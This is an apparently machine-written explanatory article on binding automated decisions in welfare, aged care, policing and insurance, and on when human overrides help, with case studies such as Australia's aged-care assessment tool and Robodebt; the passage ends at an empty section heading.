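# Automated decisions that people must follow, and when overriding them helps

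## What makes an automated decision binding

An automated decision is an outcome that software produces for a case, such as the amount of a benefit, the size of a traffic fine or the number of days of nursing care that an insurer will cover. Many of these outcomes are only advice to the person who handles the case. Others are binding, which means that person cannot replace them, or cannot do so without serious consequences. Tax offices and benefit agencies have issued binding decisions in large numbers for decades, and similar arrangements now exist in medicine, aviation and finance.

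In a hypothetical case, a caseworker in a housing benefit office opens the file of a woman whose adult son moved out in March. The software uses the population register, which still lists the son in her household, so it deducts £70 a month for his share of the rent. The caseworker has the son's new lease and knows the deduction is wrong, but the only button on the screen issues the decision letter. The caseworker presses it and tells the woman how to appeal.

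The lease is private information, a fact about the case that is available to the person but not to the system. The caseworker lacks discretion, the authority to decide a case on grounds that the rule or model does not contain. If the £70 deduction took effect only once the caseworker adopted it, it would be a recommendation, and the caseworker would decide based on the lease.

### Written rules can bind as tightly as machine learning

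Some software applies written rules that a person set beforehand, such as "if an adult child lives in the home, deduct £70". Other software applies a fitted model, a formula whose weights come from data about past cases. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, counts both as automated decision-making in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). The kind of software used is a poor guide to how binding a decision is.

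Under universal credit, Britain's main benefit for people of working age, a simple calculation determines how much a claimant receives. Each month, the software subtracts a work allowance from the claimant's earnings and deducts 63% of the remainder from the maximum award. It counts pay in the month the claimant receives it. Danielle Johnson, a school dinner lady, earned £472 a month, and her employer paid her on the last working day. Her assessment period began on the last day of the month. When that day fell on a weekend, her employer paid her early, so she received two months' pay in one assessment period and none in the next, as the Court of Appeal explained in *Secretary of State for Work And Pensions v Johnson & Ors* (2020).

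With the £292 allowance that applied in 2020, the sums run as follows:

- Two ordinary months: 2 × 0.63 × (472 − 292) = £226.80 deducted.
- One month with double pay and one with none: 0.63 × (944 − 292) + 0 = £410.76 deducted.

She loses £183.96, which is 63% of the allowance that went unused in the empty month. The calculation uses no machine learning, and every input is accurate. The government department that runs the benefit defended the result by saying that it makes millions of these calculations every month, and that automation needs clear inputs and cannot be held up while someone judges which month a payment really belongs to.

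In the Netherlands, too, computers decide many cases by simple calculation. *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) reports that they decided 77% of child benefit cases in 2014 and about 90% of the 11 million tax returns that citizens file each year. Written rules can still become hard to read later. In both agencies, the rules were so deeply embedded in old code that even the IT staff could hardly isolate them.

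### Three sources of binding force

The story of the caseworker leaves out why the letter had to be sent. There are three possible reasons, and each needs its own test.

**Law or policy may forbid the person from changing the result.** *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) gives the example of Dutch speeding fines. Until 1990, a public prosecutor could reduce a fine if the driver showed convincingly that a traffic sign had been missing. A new law then set a fixed fine for each offence, whatever the circumstances, and removed that power. Such a result can be unfair but still lawful, so the driver's objection is really to the rule.

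**The software may offer no way to enter a different result.** British regulations allow some people to claim universal credit up to a month before they qualify, and official guidance names young people leaving local authority care as one such group. The Child Poverty Action Group (CPAG), a charity, reports in *You reap what you code* (2023) that the department never programmed the system to accept these claims. One 17-year-old applied in the month before turning 18, was refused, and did not get a new claim in until two weeks after the birthday. CPAG calls the omission arguably unlawful. The department replies that the regulations allow it to accept early claims but do not require it to. Even on that reading, its staff have a power they cannot use. An article in the Law Gazette describes a similar gap in which the online system will not process a claim without a national insurance number,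 although the law does not require claimants to have one first. Designers use the term "hard block" for a control that nobody can bypass and "soft warning" for one that the user can dismiss.

**Overriding a decision may be too risky for a caseworker, even when it is permitted and technically possible.** Whether the decision is binding then depends on what happens to people who override it. NaviHealth, a subsidiary of the American insurer UnitedHealth, used an algorithm called nH Predict to project how long patients would stay in nursing homes. *Denied by AI*, the news site STAT's entry for the Online Journalism Awards, says that NaviHealth set a target of keeping stays within 1% of the projected days, and that employees who did not keep close to the projections faced dismissal. In a lawsuit over the algorithm, the plaintiffs' *Amended Complaint* (2024) also alleges that the company disciplined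 and dismissed staff who deviated, but it cites STAT's reporting, so it is not independent confirmation. UnitedHealth told Healthcare Dive, a trade publication, that it does not use nH Predict to decide coverage. The case had survived a major challenge by September 2026, according to Potter's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (2026). If the allegation is true, nH Predict's projections were in effect binding, even though the companies called the tool a guide.

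Whether a consequence of overriding a decision is "serious" is a matter of degree under any definition. Losing a job is serious, while having to write a two-line note explaining the change is not. Most real arrangements fall somewhere between, like the Polish job centres that the EDPS describes. Advisers there were formally allowed to change the category an algorithm gave each job seeker, but they had heavy caseloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or banned changes because they feared scrutiny from above.

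An automated decision is often binding for more than one reason. Bovens and Zouridis note that the Dutch fines agency was not equipped to reduce a fine even if the law had allowed it. In the Johnson case, the department argued that changing the assessment periods would require a complete rebuild of the computer system, according to *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making* by the British law reform charity JUSTICE. The campaign group Privacy International reports a claimed cost of at least £7.5 million for a new calculation system, with as many as 85,000 claimants affected. It is therefore worth checking whether the law permits an override, whether the software allows one, and whether staff expect a reprimand for making one. If only the law changes, caseworkers may still have no field in which to enter an override, and even with that field they may not use it if they expect a reprimand.

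### What counts as an override

A person overrides an automated decision when they replace its outcome in one case, before or as it takes effect. People often use "override" for four other acts that can give the woman in the housing case her £70 back.

| Act | What the person changes | When | Cases affected | In the housing case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Override | The outcome | Before or as it takes effect | One | The caseworker strikes out the deduction |
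| Input change | The facts that the software uses | Before the software runs | One | The caseworker takes the son off the household list |
| Review | The outcome | After it has taken effect | One | A tribunal restores the money on appeal |
| Shutdown | The method of deciding | At any time | All | The office stops the software and works out awards by hand |
| Rule-setting | The rule | Before the cases arise | All later ones | The ministry lets a lease outweigh the register |

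When an automated decision is wrong because it relies on a false fact, correcting the input is usually better than overriding the decision, because the rule then gives the right answer. This doesn't help when the facts are right but the rule ignores the one that matters, as in Johnson's case, where the pay dates were correct.

Review differs from an override mainly in that the person affected bears the loss until the decision is corrected. The universal credit claimants told the court they had incurred overdraft fees, interest on short-term loans and, in some cases, court fees to avoid eviction, all before a judge looked at the sums. Review also happens only if somebody asks for it. Under the Dutch fines system, an official first examined a case when the driver appealed, and few drivers did. Even a successful challenge may not undo everything. Zouridis and colleagues found that the Dutch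 tax and child benefit systems had difficulty applying corrections retroactively. Once a decision was stored as a code in a database, staff could not delete it when the decision was withdrawn, and could only attach a note saying it was wrong.

Shutting down the software makes sense when its decisions are generally wrong. One bad award among thousands of good ones is a poor reason to send every claimant back to manual processing.

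The Johnson case ended in rule-setting, because the outcome changed how a whole class of people was treated. The Court of Appeal held that it was irrational for the minister to provide no alternative way of calculating the claimants' earnings, as Hall explains in *UC and 'double payment' of wages*. Amending regulations followed in November 2020. According to JUSTICE, they let the department treat one of two wage payments as belonging to a different period, for claimants with regular monthly pay. A hardship clause, which Bovens and Zouridis recommend for rigid systems, is harder to classify. The legislature writes it in advance, but it authorizes officials to depart from the rule in a single case. An official who uses it before the decision takes effect is overriding the decision, and one who uses it on appeal is reviewing it.

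### Two hard cases

Suppose an assessor fills in a questionnaire about an older person's needs, like those Australia's aged care system uses, and software turns the answers into a score. The score is too low for the help the assessor thinks the person needs, so the assessor changes "sometimes" to "often" in two places and gets the desired result.

By the definitions above, this is an input change, because the software still produced the outcome and the assessor replaced nothing. In substance, though, the assessor has decided the case. *Displacement as Regulation* (Raso, 2017) describes this practice among welfare caseworkers in Ontario, where new software threatened to turn them into data-entry clerks. They learned which entries would produce the decision they thought the client's needs and the law called for. Their colleagues knew about it, but managers, auditors and clients could not see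 it. The study is qualitative and does not show how common the practice is.

Distinguishing an override from an adjusted answer matters because the two leave different records. An override leaves both the software's result and the person's on file, so they can be compared later. An adjusted answer leaves only one result, which appears to be the software's own, based on honest data. An agency that finds no overrides in its files may therefore conclude that staff agree with the software when they have been steering its results. The burden is also uneven, because the same score binds a scrupulous assessor but hardly binds a colleague who is willing to shade the answers. Shading an answer does not always make it false, since "sometimes" and "often" may both be fair descriptions of the same person.

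The other hard case is the opposite. A manager has full authority to reject the software's results, a working button for doing so, and no penalty to fear, but signs every result without reading it.

These results are recommendations, because each takes effect only when the manager adopts it. But when the manager signs without reading, the outcomes are the same as if there were no manager, and the EDPS cites the term "quasi-automation" for such arrangements. Whether the decisions are binding depends on why the manager does not read, because "binding" describes what a person is able to do about a result, which may differ from what they do. If the employer allows ten seconds a file, the manager has too little time to read, and practice has made the decisions binding. The decisions do not bind if the manager has time and simply trusts the software, which is automation bias, the tendency to accept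 an automated output without enough checking. Whether signing without reading satisfies a law that demands human involvement is a separate question.

### How discretion moved to the designers

By the early 1980s, officials at the Dutch student grants department were in much the same position as that manager. They formally assessed each application, but in practice, Bovens and Zouridis write, they "merely pressed a button" to accept what the computer proposed.

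Before computers, grant officers had a great deal of power. They judged each student personally, and not always well. They gave women less because they assumed women could sew their own clothes, and the head of the department once saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone with a car could pay for an education. From the mid-1960s, computers stored the files and printed the letters. Automating one step meant standardising the steps before it, so each improvement left officers a little less room for judgement. A 1986 law completed the change. Clerks now typed in the forms, the computer decided, and a person considered the case only if the student objected. About ten years later, the clerks' jobs began to disappear too, because students were entering the data themselves.

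Bovens and Zouridis call the three stages street-level, screen-level and system-level bureaucracy. The first name comes from the political scientist Michael Lipsky, who argued in 1980 that officials who deal directly with the public make policy through their daily choices. Bovens and Zouridis argue that this power moved to the people who design the software. Designers have to turn a statute's vague terms into conditions that a computer can apply. In doing so, they settle what those terms mean for every applicant, without meeting any of them. The designers of the student grants system built in their own interpretation of the rules on travel expenses, and an administrative court later rejected it.

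The argument rests on two Dutch agencies, and its authors limit it to large offices that decide thousands of similar cases under detailed law, and leave out teaching, nursing and policing. A later study by Jorna and Wagenaar (2007), which Zouridis and colleagues discuss in their update, found that front-line staff in such agencies still had discretion to interpret and choose, which the software had hidden but not removed. Officials also still decide the cases that designers have the software set aside, such as a Dutch tax return that triggers a fraud rule or a child benefit claim for a birth abroad.

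## Benefits and care: decisions that staff cannot change

In Dutch student grants, the power to decide cases moved from officials to programmers over about twenty years. Australia's aged-care assessors lost that power on 1 November 2025. That day, a programme called Support at Home began paying for help in older people's own homes, and software called the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT) began setting how much each person could spend. An assessor still interviews the applicant but can no longer change the funding level, even after concluding that it is wrong.

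### From an interview to a funding level

Officials told a Senate inquiry that about 24% of these interviews take place by phone, and that interviewing a person with complex needs can take three hours, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*. The assessor enters answers about mobility, memory, daily tasks and living circumstances, and adds results from whichever of 11 standard clinical tests apply. The software turns these into scores, then applies rules to place the person in one of eight levels, according to Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care*.

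Annual Support at Home budgets range from A$10,731 at level 1 to A$78,106 at level 8, according to *What do Support at Home classifications mean?*, a guide from the care-services company Mable. Level 4 provides A$7,731 a year more than level 3, and level 8 provides A$19,958 more than level 7.

Internal papers that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released under freedom-of-information law describe three layers in the calculation:

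1. **Abilities:** what the person can do without help.
2. **Met needs:** how much of the help they need is already in place.
3. **Compounding factors:** anything that makes the case harder than others with similar abilities and similar help.

Section 81-10 of the Aged Care Rules 2025 sets out how abilities and met needs count, but it omits the regression equations for the compounding factors, which amount to a fitted model. The department says the tool is not AI, according to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA nitpicks ‘AI’ v ‘algorithm’ rather than answer the question*. The national audit office (ANAO) calls it a rules-based algorithm in *Aged care single assessment system*. That description fits the rules for abilities and met needs better than the equations for compounding factors.

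Open Forum's *Australia’s aged care algorithm comes under fire* explains that the algorithm also drew on experts' estimates, based on assessment answers, of how much support people would need. The article adds that no study shows how well the results predict the services people go on to use.

A separate algorithm sets a priority category, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). Someone can therefore get a suitable budget and still wait too long for it.

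Assessors can also type notes, but neither the level nor the priority depends on them. Suppose a man's wife does all his lifting and is about to have surgery that will leave her unable to do it. If the form has no question about next month, the assessor can only record the surgery in a note. The note helps the assessor write the man's support plan, which sets out how to spend the budget, but it doesn't affect the size of the budget. Julia Atkinson, an official at the department, told the Senate inquiry that feeding the notes into the algorithm was "not practical".

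### What assessors could change before and after 1 November 2025

The designers originally expected people to correct the tool, and assessors could override its results in a small 2022 trial in which actors played older people. HelloCare (2025) reports that guidance from May 2025 still let assessors accept or adjust a result, and that the screens had buttons for both. But according to The Medical Republic, the government had apparently decided to remove the override about a year earlier, in the run-up to the 2024–25 budget.

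The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Aged Care Assessment Manual* (2025), which assessment organisations have to follow, took effect with the new programme. A departmental briefing on the manual lists the remaining overrides. Assessors may override the tool's result to recommend residential care or a short-term programme, such as end-of-life care or rehabilitation. If they recommend ongoing help at home, they must accept the level the tool assigns. The briefing gives the example of a person whom the tool places at level 5, and it rules out moving anyone from level 3 to level 4. It makes no exception for First Nations people, and its answer to a question about hardship only repeats the description of the three layers.

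The override button stayed on the screen. When an assessor presses it, a prompt for a reason appears, and the result can then change. But the department planned to monitor use of the button from the first day and to raise improper uses with the assessor's employer as part of contract management, though it promised to be "supportive and educational" at first. The law and the contract therefore make the result binding, while the software gives only a soft warning.

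In March 2026, Senator Paul Scarr argued in *Senate Speech* that the ban on overrides appears in the user guide, while section 81-10 doesn't mention overriding. The department answers that the section sets the criteria for each level, so a person who meets the criteria for level 5 cannot lawfully receive level 6. The department's reading seems better, because a rule that fully defines each outcome doesn't need a separate clause against departing from it. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, later agreed that assessors have no authority to override. On this reading, rewriting the user guide would not restore the override.

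A person still formally makes the decision, because an official called an assessment delegate approves the level. When Senator David Pocock asked what the delegate was for, Atkinson replied that the delegate checks that the assessor has filled in the tool properly, and that the assessor's decision is "to run the algorithm". Checking the inputs is useful, since a wrong answer about stairs or memory can move someone a whole level. But a delegate who finds every answer correct and the result absurd must still approve it. Officials couldn't tell the inquiry how often delegates had challenged a result.

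### The department's reasons, and what the trial tested

Greg Pugh, the official in charge of home support, told the inquiry that assessors' discretion under the old system had led people with similar needs to get very different help, depending on where they lived and who assessed them. Assessors approved 20–25% of home-care packages at the highest level nationally, but as many as 60% in some jurisdictions. He also cited the old programme's unspent funds, which had reached A$4 billion, as a sign that some people had received more than they needed. The department has also pointed out that aged-care money is limited, so a generous assessment in one town leaves less for people waiting elsewhere.

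The regional figures are a serious argument against unlimited discretion. Older or sicker populations may explain part of the gap, but only a large difference in health would explain 60% against 20–25%. The figures are a weaker argument for banning overrides, because an agency could let assessors depart from the tool in a small share of cases and require a written reason for each.

The department's other main defence is that it built the algorithm on data from more than 22,000 assessments. Assessors collected 22,002 of them in a three-month trial that began in April 2023. The trial was meant to gather data for designing a classification system, so it could not test a finished one. Liao's *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* reports that officials conceded at a Senate hearing that nobody had trialled the algorithm before its rollout. Officials also said they had not consulted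 anyone on the final version, according to Rintoul's *Health officials reveal no audit on algorithm which assesses older Aussies*.

Taylor Fry, a consultancy that the department hired to review the trial data, found that assessors used the memory tests very little in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them how important the tests were. Fewer than 3% of participants completed the depression scale or either of the incontinence scales, probably because few met the conditions for them. More importantly, the consultants assessed only whether the data were good enough to build a classification system that would work alongside human funding decisions. They wrote that it was "out of scope" to assess whether such a system would perform well enough to remove the human decision-maker. They also advised that a system meant for funding should first run for a period without affecting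 anyone's money.

The department later gathered more evidence, and says that over 200,000 assessments from 2024–25 informed changes to the algorithm. That much data makes a large statistical error less likely, but the Ombudsman noted that the trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. The amount of data is also little evidence of how the tool handles unusual cases, where an assessor would want to override it. On 3 June 2026 the government set up a separate priority route for people with motor neurone disease, after the tool had repeatedly underestimated how urgent their cases were. These patients can lose the use of their limbs within months, and an assessor who knows the diagnosis can anticipate this even when the assessment answers describe someone who can still walk.

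### Why the review figures are not an error rate

An older person who disagrees with a level has 28 days to ask the department to review it. Liao reports 989 such requests since November 2025, against 170 in the whole of 2024–25 under the previous system. By early June 2026 the department had finalised 606 of them:

| Outcome | Requests |
| --- | --- |
| Decision affirmed | 92 |
| Decision varied or set aside | 132 |
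| Request withdrawn | 215 |
| No legal standing | 102 |
| Total of the published categories | 541 |

The categories fall 65 short of 606, and the published figures do not explain the gap.

Critics and defenders of the tool can draw very different conclusions from these numbers. Of the 224 requests that ended in a decision to affirm or change the result, 132 (59%) led to a change. Those 132 are 22% of all 606 finalised requests. They are also about 0.05% of the assessments in the first half of 2026, which Sam Rae, the minister responsible for aged care, put at around 250,000 (Aged Care Insite, 2026). The periods don't match exactly, but this hardly matters at such a scale.

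None of these percentages measures how often the tool is wrong. People choose whether to ask for a review, and somebody who received too much money has no reason to. Somebody who received too little may be too ill to ask, or may not know that they can. When a review does succeed, the reason may be that the assessor entered an answer wrongly or that new evidence came in, and neither is much evidence of a fault in the formula. An affirmed decision may still be a poor one, because the reviewer presumably has to classify the person under the same rules, and cannot consider the surgery next month if those rules leave it out.

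The share also depends on which cases the department finishes first. At an earlier count, officials had finalised 181 reviews and changed 24 of the decisions, or 13%. If both counts belong to the same series, the department changed about 25% of the next 425 decisions it reviewed.

The figures show a sharp rise in complaints. If the 989 requests arrived over seven months, that is about 140 a month, compared with 14 a month before. Publicity and the arrival of a new programme may explain some of the increase. To estimate the tool's error rate, independent experts would have to assess a random sample of applicants without seeing the tool's results, and then compare their assessments with those results. Even that would measure how often the tool disagrees with experts, who also disagree with each other.

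### The Ombudsman, the Senate and the government's alternative

The Ombudsman's report of 26 October 2026 found that the department had administered the system unreasonably. According to EconoTimes, it also found that the department had not complied with two recommendations from the royal commission on Robodebt, an earlier failed system of automated welfare debts. One recommendation was for a route to review, plain-language explanations, and public access to the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions. The other was for a body to monitor and audit such decisions.

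The Ombudsman called the tool a "technological black box". A year earlier, an official had written in an internal email that it was "not a black box model" and that independent experts could examine it. The two statements are compatible because officials could read the equations, but people outside the department could not for most of the tool's first year. The department published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October 2026, though the Ombudsman said it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use the information to reproduce a result.

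The investigation did not test whether the tool's clinical results were correct or establish how often they were wrong. Its criticism is about authority and explanation, and would stand even if the formula were fairly accurate. Evidence of wrong results comes mainly from individual cases. Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool* (2026) reports that Ageing Australia, which represents care providers, said it had given the government more than 150 examples. Providers are paid from these budgets, so they have an interest in higher levels. *Submission to the Support at Home program Senate inquiry* (2026), from the Inspector-General of Aged Care, an official watchdog, also lists flaws in the tool among the settings that may be undermining the programme.

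The Senate had already acted. On 2 July 2026 it passed a bill to restore the override, as the party statement The Greens' *Labor’s failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate* (2026) records. The bill has three main parts:

- Qualified assessors could replace the result when they believe the tool has understated a person's needs or priority.
- Decision notices would have to explain how the tool was used.
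- Anyone assessed since 1 November 2025 could ask for a backdated reassessment.

According to Aged Care Insite, the override would only let assessors raise a result. That fits the complaints, but assessors could not correct a result that was too generous, and the override could only increase total spending. The bill must also pass the House of Representatives, where the Labor government has a majority, and Labor senators had voted against it. In late October, assessors still had no power to replace a result.

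The government prefers a narrower arrangement. *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* (Egan, 2026) reports that, on the day of the vote, Rae promised a new form of human intervention in contested cases, which the government would develop over the winter. The government also introduced a function that lets assessors reopen an assessment and change the answers, after which the algorithm sets the level again (The Medical Republic, *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing*).

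Reopening the file helps when an answer was wrong. When every answer was right, the assessor can get a better result only by slightly misstating one, as the Ontario caseworkers did. The file then looks the same as one reopened to fix a real mistake.

The Ombudsman recommended a law that would let delegates replace the tool's result with their own decision when the result is clinically inappropriate or against the older person's interests. The department "noted" the recommendation without committing to it, and pointed to its escalation process for complex cases. It expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027. An independent review of how the tool sets levels and priorities is due to report in the first half of 2027.

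### A power that the software left out

The IAT has an override button, but the law forbids using it. Another Australian system, the Targeted Compliance Framework, had the opposite fault. It governs the tasks that unemployed people must complete to receive benefits, such as applying for jobs and attending appointments. People who repeatedly miss these tasks enter a "Penalty Zone", where a first failure costs them one week's payment and a second costs two. After a third, their payment is cancelled and they must wait four weeks and apply again. The basic payment starts at A$715.10 a fortnight, so the wait alone costs them at least A$1,430.

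Until April 2022, the law required the decision-maker to impose the penalty if the person had no reasonable excuse. Parliament then changed the wording from "must" to "may", and the decision-maker had to consider whether losing the payment was an appropriate response to the failure. The explanatory papers gave the example of someone who misses a morning appointment but turns up later the same day.

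The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) describes what happened in practice:

1. An official considered whether the person had a reasonable excuse for the third failure.
2. If not satisfied, the official recorded the failure on the computer.
3. The software immediately cancelled the payment.

The new decision had to come after recording the failure and before cancelling the payment, but the software had no step for it. Officials didn't make it on their own initiative either. Nobody had changed their procedures, because the employment department believed the amendment merely described existing practice. Its policy team assumed that the lawyers drafting the amendment knew how the automation worked, while the lawyers assumed that the policy team understood what the new wording required.

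The cancellations continued until the head of the department paused them in July 2024. By then 964 people had lost their payments unlawfully, and another 45 had their payments cancelled automatically under a related provision after the pause. These figures count decisions made without the required judgement. Some of the cancellations would surely have gone ahead even if an official had exercised it, so the figures do not show how many people would have kept their payments.

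An override by front-line staff would have worked well here. A trained official was already looking at each case, had spoken to the person or read their explanation, and had legal authority to spare them. The software needed one more question before the cancellation, and staff needed instructions on how to answer it. The instructions matter as much as the question because officials won't use this authority if they don't know they have it.

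The rule, as Parliament had amended it, was not at fault, but the system had other defects that case-by-case judgement would not have fixed. In April 2020 the department's IT staff found an error that had kept an estimated 1,165 people in the Penalty Zone for too long. An official checking one of those files would have seen a person properly listed there and no sign that the date was wrong. The consultancy Deloitte concluded in June 2025 that nobody could give assurance about the integrity of the system's decisions. In December 2025 the Ombudsman published a second report, and the employment department (DEWR) accepted the recommendations addressed to it, according to its *Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman's report* (2025).

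### Debts that no official had checked

Robodebt, which ran from 2015 to 2019, was a far larger failure, and most of its harm came from assuming that people earned the same amount every fortnight. Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight, but the tax office held only yearly totals for most people, so the welfare agency divided those totals by 26.

Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 from July to December, loses her job, and claims benefits from January to June. She truthfully reports no income for those 13 fortnights. The averaging gives her A$1,000 in each of them, so it appears that she concealed A$13,000. In the automated version, which began in 2016, the rest went as follows:

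1. The software compared the tax data with the income she had reported and found a mismatch.
2. It sent her a letter asking her to confirm or correct her income online, sometimes for a period several years earlier.
3. If she didn't reply, or no longer had her payslips, it applied the average.
4. It calculated a debt, and the agency began to collect it.

Staff had previously examined the mismatches themselves and could ask employers for payroll records. They handled about 20,000 cases a year, while the software at its peak started about that many a week. In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt based only on averaged income was unlawful. When the court approved a settlement in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth* (2021), the judge said the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.73 billion from about 433,000 people.

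The royal commission concluded in 2023, in a passage quoted by the Commonwealth Ombudsman, that "removing the human element" was a key factor in the harm. Automation did increase the scale of the harm and make debts harder to correct. An official who could check the file and make phone calls would have cleared many people whose pay varied through the year. But officials had applied averaging by hand in the scheme's first year, and those debts were unlawful too. The rule was at fault, and an official who applied it faithfully would have reached the same figure as the software. Some staff saw the problem, including Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer who warned senior officials in 2017 that the agency was raising debts people did not owe. An override would have let her help the people whose files she opened, but someone senior had to stop the scheme to help the rest.

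Michigan made a similar mistake and also accused people of fraud. Its unemployment agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013. The software compared benefit claims with the wages employers reported each quarter, and in some cases spread a quarter's wages evenly across its weeks. When it found a discrepancy, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, often through an online account they had stopped using. A claimant who did not answer within ten days could receive an automatic finding of fraud. The penalty was four times the disputed amount, on top of repayment, and the state could take it from wages and tax refunds.

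The agency stopped making fully automatic findings in 2015 and later reviewed them. Robert Charette reports in *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* (2018) that 85% of the 40,195 findings the software had made alone were wrong, or about 34,000 cases. Staff had taken some part in another 22,589 findings, and 44% of those were wrong.

These figures don't show that human involvement halved the error rate, because the cases that reached staff may have differed from the others. Still, the 44% error rate in those cases suggests that putting a person in the process would not have been enough. Fraud requires intent, and a caseworker could often have found an innocent explanation by telephoning the claimant. With only the discrepancy and an unanswered questionnaire, a caseworker had little more to go on than the software did. The main fault was the rule that treated silence as evidence of guilt,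 and overrides would have helped only if staff had also had the time and the duty to investigate.

### Arkansas's home-care formula

The closest parallel to the IAT is in Arkansas. Until 2016, nurses who visited disabled people on the state's Medicaid programme decided how many hours of home care each should have. The state then began using a formula instead. Nurses still asked the questions, but software sorted the answers into tiers, each with a fixed number of hours. Colin Lecher, in *What Happens When an Algorithm Cuts Your Health Care* (2018), describes how Tammy Dobbs, a woman with cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours a week to 32 although her condition had not improved, and how the nurse could not change or explain the figure.

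Two errors in the software emerged only when a lawsuit led the formula's designer to check how the state was calculating its results. The software did not properly account for diabetes, and it handled cerebral palsy wrongly, which affected hundreds of people and mostly lowered their hours. A nurse with an override could have restored Dobbs's care on the day of the visit, because Dobbs plainly still needed it. But the nurse could not have known that the same coding error was cutting hours across the state. In Australia, outside experts could check such calculations without a lawsuit if the department published enough detail for them to reproduce a person's level.

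## Overrides that exist on paper but are rarely used

Unlike the Arkansas nurse, who had no way to restore Tammy Dobbs's hours, Spanish police officers can correct the software they use, but they seldom do. When the police learn that a woman's partner or former partner has been violent, an officer fills in a form about the abuse, the man and the woman's circumstances. A system called VioGén then assigns her a risk level, which determines how much police protection she gets. Officers accept that level about 95% of the time, according to officials cited in *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), a New York Times investigation reprinted in The Star. VioGén had 106,972 active cases on 30 September 2026, according to AIthropology Lab's *Quién carga con la prueba* (2026).

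The current rules, in the Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), let officers override a level by raising it when they see signs of danger that the form does not cover. The rules do not provide for lowering a level, so an officer who thinks it is too high must still follow it.

### Trust in the answer on the screen

Automation bias is the most familiar explanation for a low override rate. People usually see the software's answer before they have formed a view, so they start from it. Disagreeing then takes more effort than agreeing, because they have to find a reason and a better answer.

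Experts are also prone to following wrong automated suggestions. In a 2023 experiment that the EDPS describes, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that appeared to come from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced chose correctly 82% and 46% of the time.

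Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, also tested people who had no advice, which makes the effect of the advice easier to see. They chose questions on which GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, had little confidence in its own answer. Participants given advice saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, before giving their own. They adopted the model's suggestion 77% of the time when its answer was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong.

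The 61% figure is less bad than it sounds, because the advice did not make people less accurate on the questions the model got wrong. They were right 24.6% of the time with advice and 19.3% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants who rejected a wrong suggestion were still right only 28.9% of the time, because many of the questions were very hard and the participants were online workers, not specialists. To override well, a person has to suspect an error and also know the right answer. Many people in this experiment probably didn't know the right answer, and warning them about automation bias would not have helped with that.

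### Too little time

European data-protection guidance, quoted in *Human involvement in autonomous decision-making systems*, says that a reviewer of an automated decision must have the authority and competence to change it. A reviewer with both still needs time to look for errors, and the employer may set a pace that doesn't allow it.

The American insurer Cigna is the best-known example. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported on PxDx, a system that checked the diagnosis on a claim against a list of those Cigna accepted for the test or treatment. If the diagnosis wasn't on the list, the claim went into a batch for a company doctor to deny. Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that signing 50 denials took about ten seconds.

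Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It says PxDx is a simple sorting tool that uses no AI and speeds up payment for routine, low-cost procedures. It also says the tool doesn't keep anyone from getting care, because it runs after treatment. Patients can still have to pay for that treatment themselves. In March 2025 a federal judge in California let part of a proposed class action over the system proceed, deciding only that some of the claims were plausible enough to be heard.

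The doctors could not have read the files in 1.2 seconds each, but that does not mean the denials were wrong. If Cigna's list of diagnoses was sound, a doctor who read every file might have reached nearly the same results. The signatures were still misleading because they implied that a doctor had made a medical judgement about each patient.

### Extra work for those who disagree

An official who has time to read each file may still not have time to disagree with the system. Officers who reject VioGén's result must write an additional report explaining why, according to *El Estado algorítmico y la abdicación del criterio humano* (Martínez Cristóbal, 2026), which draws on a 2022 audit by the consultancy Eticas. One police unit in Málaga handles about ten reports of gender violence a day (BBC, *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed*). Suppose an officer there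 doubts three of the ten risk levels, and each additional report takes 20 minutes. Accepting those three levels takes three clicks, while rejecting them takes an hour.

Raising the risk level also creates work for weeks afterwards. Under the 2025 rules, police must reassess a high-risk case at least every seven days, but a low-risk case with no court measures only every 90 days. If the level stays high for 90 days, that means at least 12 reassessments instead of one. Each level also comes with compulsory protection measures. If the unit can't provide them all, the officer has to notify superiors and record the problem in the system. An officer who believes a woman is in more danger than her assessed level indicates may still hesitate to raise it, because that could take patrols away from someone else.

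Asking for reasons discourages careless overrides and leaves a record that others can check. But if officers must give reasons only when they disagree, even a correct override takes more work than agreeing. Requiring a supervisor to approve every change has the same effect, because the officer has to persuade a second person, who may be just as busy and has not met the woman.

### Targets that count departures

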